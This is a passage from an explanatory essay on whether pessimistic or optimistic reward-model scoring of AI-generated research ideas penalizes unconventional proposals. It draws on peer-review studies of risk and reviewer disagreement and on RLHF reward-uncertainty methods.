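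### Is imitation a fair price?

A defender of pessimism can reply that staying near proven work is worth the loss, because most departures from it are bad. Suppose one unconventional idea in twenty is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. If the reward model can't distinguish the good ones from the rest, an unconventional idea is worth 0.05 on average, compared with 0.62 for idea A. An expert check that kept every good idea would still have to remove about 97% of the bad ones before the remaining ideas were worth as much as A on average.

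That argument is strong for a laboratory that can choose only one project, but weaker for one that can try several ideas cheaply and keep the best. The comparison with A also matters less if the laboratory would have thought of A anyway, because a generator that proposes A then adds nothing.

The defense also assumes that the ideas missing from the record are mostly bad. Whether they are depends on how well research funders and reviewers judge unusual proposals, and there is some direct evidence about that.

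### How reviewers treat risk

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 funding periods of the standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. Investigators can apply to renew the grant at the end of each period, and about 45% of the grants continued. They define risk taking as committing to a project whose outcomes are more spread out, less well understood or less well charted than those of the alternatives. This covers both outcome risk and a lack of knowledge about the average outcome.

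They measured risk in four ways, using the papers from the initial funding period. The table compares renewal rates for the riskiest and safest tenths of grants, after adjusting for the investigator's age and record, the institution, the review panel and other factors.

| Measure | What counts as risky | Drop in renewal rate | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
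| Disruption | Later work cites a paper but not its sources | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Standing out | Topics that no one else in the same area works on | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

Grants whose papers combined topics in ways new to the whole biomedical literature were more likely to continue, and this increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. A reward model trained on such decisions might therefore learn to score new subject matter higher and risky plans lower, so counting new terms in the ideas it scores highest wouldn't reveal the bias against risky plans.

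A lower renewal rate could mean that the risky projects were worse. To check, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at the grants that were renewed. If reviewers had held risky projects to a higher standard, the renewed ones should do better. Patents cited the later papers from riskier grants more often on all four measures, although the result for extreme outcomes reversed after an adjustment for earlier productivity.

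This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of the labels are biased in the same way as the virus idea's. Patent citations capture only one kind of value, and a better average among the successful grants doesn't show that borderline risky grants deserved renewal. The data also include only projects that had already won funding once, and Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty would be larger among all applicants.

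An experiment supports the idea that risk lowers scores. In *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, Gallo and Schmaling showed 605 reviewers mock comments on an invented proposal. The odds of a worse overall score were about 22 times as high when the comments mentioned a lack of pilot studies, 15 times as high when they mentioned an inexperienced investigator, and 36 times as high when they mentioned both. These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for missing pilot studies ranges from 5 to 85.

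According to the published version, *Peer review* (2022), risks predicted the scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did. But a missing pilot study is a weakness as well as a risk, so the reviewers may have been right to lower their scores.

Not every field's reviews show a bias against unusual work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared 8,586 accepted and 13,716 rejected papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR. The two groups had almost the same average disruptiveness, and a paper's average review score had practically no correlation with how disruptive it was. A reward model trained on those scores might not penalize disruptive ideas, but it wouldn't help identify them either.

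### What disagreement among reviewers can tell

If averaging scores pushes bold proposals down the ranking, funders might do better to look for ideas that divide reviewers. The NIH averages its reviewers' scores and mostly funds proposals in order of the average. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 NIH-funded biomedical researchers to rank real project descriptions with invented review scores. Each researcher ranked four projects at a time and saw thirty scores for each, along with the average and a measure of spread.

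When average scores were equal, the researchers preferred projects whose scores showed more disagreement. Increasing the variance of a project's scores by one standard deviation raised its chance of selection by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 18 points for a one-standard-deviation rise in the average. The preference was stronger for projects close to a researcher's own field. In a second experiment with 250 other researchers, those whose budget was cut tended to drop the projects with more disagreement.

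When Carson's team applied the researchers' preferences to four sets of review scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed on average, or 10% with the preferences of those closest to the subject. This shows what scientists want funders to do, but not that projects with divided reviews turn out better. Only 9.2% of the people contacted completed either experiment.

In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) tracked citations for 227 funded biomedical applications from a pool of 2,063. Applications with better average scores earned more citations, and the very best earned about twice the usual number. Reviewer disagreement, measured by either the standard deviation or the range of scores, had no association with citations. Citations also varied no more among divisive applications, though they would have if disagreement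 marked long shots.

However, proposals with one enthusiast and several critics rarely get funded, so the sample contained few of them. Most of the disagreement came from one reviewer giving a poor score to a proposal that others liked.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided this gap by studying 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, which also publishes reviews of the papers it rejects. Wang compared rules for choosing which of these papers a funder should rescue if it could add places equal to 10% of the number accepted. The table shows how much better each rule did than a lottery, in percentiles of citations after two years.

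| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually strong supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The highest single score predicted citations well only because papers with one high score tend to have high averages, and its advantage disappeared after an adjustment for the average. A lone supporter's enthusiasm seems mostly noise, at least for predicting typical citations. Wang could find later citations for only about 70% of the papers, and the comparison doesn't cover rare breakthroughs, which are the main reason for backing a lone supporter.

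### Disagreement is not model uncertainty

Reviewers' disagreement is a poor choice of margin for an optimistic or pessimistic rule because the two measure different things. Reviewers often disagree because they weigh originality, feasibility and the investigator's record differently, as *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) explains, so collecting more ratings won't make them agree.

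Suppose 1,000 reviewers have rated one kind of idea, and half gave it 1 and half gave it 0. The average rating is close to 0.5, with a standard error of only 0.016, so there is almost no uncertainty about the average even though the reviewers could hardly disagree more. With the microphones, soil scientists might all agree about the idea if asked, but the reward model is uncertain because it has almost no data on it.

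Confusing the two can change a score enormously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for reward models that return a distribution of possible rewards r instead of a single number:

adjusted score = ± β × log( average of e^(± r/β) )

The plus signs give an optimistic score and the minus signs a pessimistic one. β is the weight on the KL penalty. Hahami's team point out that the variance is useful only if it tracks model uncertainty. If a developer instead enters the 1,000 split ratings with β = 0.1, the pessimistic score is 0.07 and the optimistic score is 0.93. Neither is a sensible estimate of the average opinion, which is known to be about 0.5.

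Labels can also contain a penalty for reviewer disagreement before a pessimistic rule adds one. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that ICLR papers with high or borderline average scores were less likely to be accepted when their scores varied more, while disagreement slightly improved the chances of papers with low averages. A reward model trained on acceptance decisions would probably learn some of this pattern, so a pessimistic rule based on reviewer disagreement would penalize divisive ideas twice.

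### Remedies and their limits

A designer can limit the penalty to scores that are likely to be too high. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) lowers the reward for any output with an uncertain score, to steer the generator toward outputs with more certain scores. PET, the method from *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), instead lowers the scores of outputs that a generator tends to produce when optimized against the reward model. Under PET, an unfamiliar idea with a middling score can escape most of the penalty.

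A simple version would cap uncertain ideas at 0.60, just below A's score. The earthquake idea would drop from 0.75 to 0.60, and the microphones would stay at 0.55. A would then rank first, as under full pessimism, but the microphones would score close to it. They would still rank below the nonsensical earthquake idea, because a penalty on high scores doesn't identify which high scores are wrong. The cap also wouldn't help the viruses, whose score is too low.

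Another remedy is to reserve some trials for ideas that the usual ranking would reject. Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one program guarantee funding for a single proposal. Wang's results suggest that choosing these ideas by a lone supporter's score is no better than a lottery, although reviewers who use a real guarantee may know things their scores don't show.

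A small reserve also takes time to produce results. If one uncertain idea in ten is good, a laboratory that reserves four of its twenty trials for uncertain ideas has a 34% chance of finding at least one good idea in a single round and an 88% chance over five rounds. If the laboratory gives all the reserved trials to the ideas with the highest upper bounds, it will never test the virus idea, so some of those trials should go to ideas chosen at random from those that pass an expert check.

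Developers can also collect more labels in areas where the reward model has few. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a fast reward model for most comparisons and sent only the uncertain ones to a more capable language model. On standard reward model tests, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of comparisons at random.

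For the microphones, twelve more labels would halve the margin, from 0.25 to 0.125. But if the labels are opinions, they improve only the estimate of opinion, and in Si's study the ratings of AI ideas fell by up to two points once researchers had carried the ideas out. This method also misses the virus idea, because that idea's score doesn't look uncertain.

Finally, developers can have experts review uncertain ideas instead of rejecting them. If a generator produces 1,000 ideas and experts spend 15 minutes on each of the 100 most uncertain, the review takes 25 hours, much less than carrying out even one bad project. The experts would reject the earthquake idea and could approve the microphone idea.

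Asking reviewers for an overall rating would bring back much of the caution that the developers were trying to avoid. Newly generated ideas never have pilot studies, and the reviewers in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment gave much worse scores when pilot studies were missing. It would be better to ask reviewers whether any step contradicts known facts and what the cheapest informative test would be, then run that test on some of the ideas that pass.
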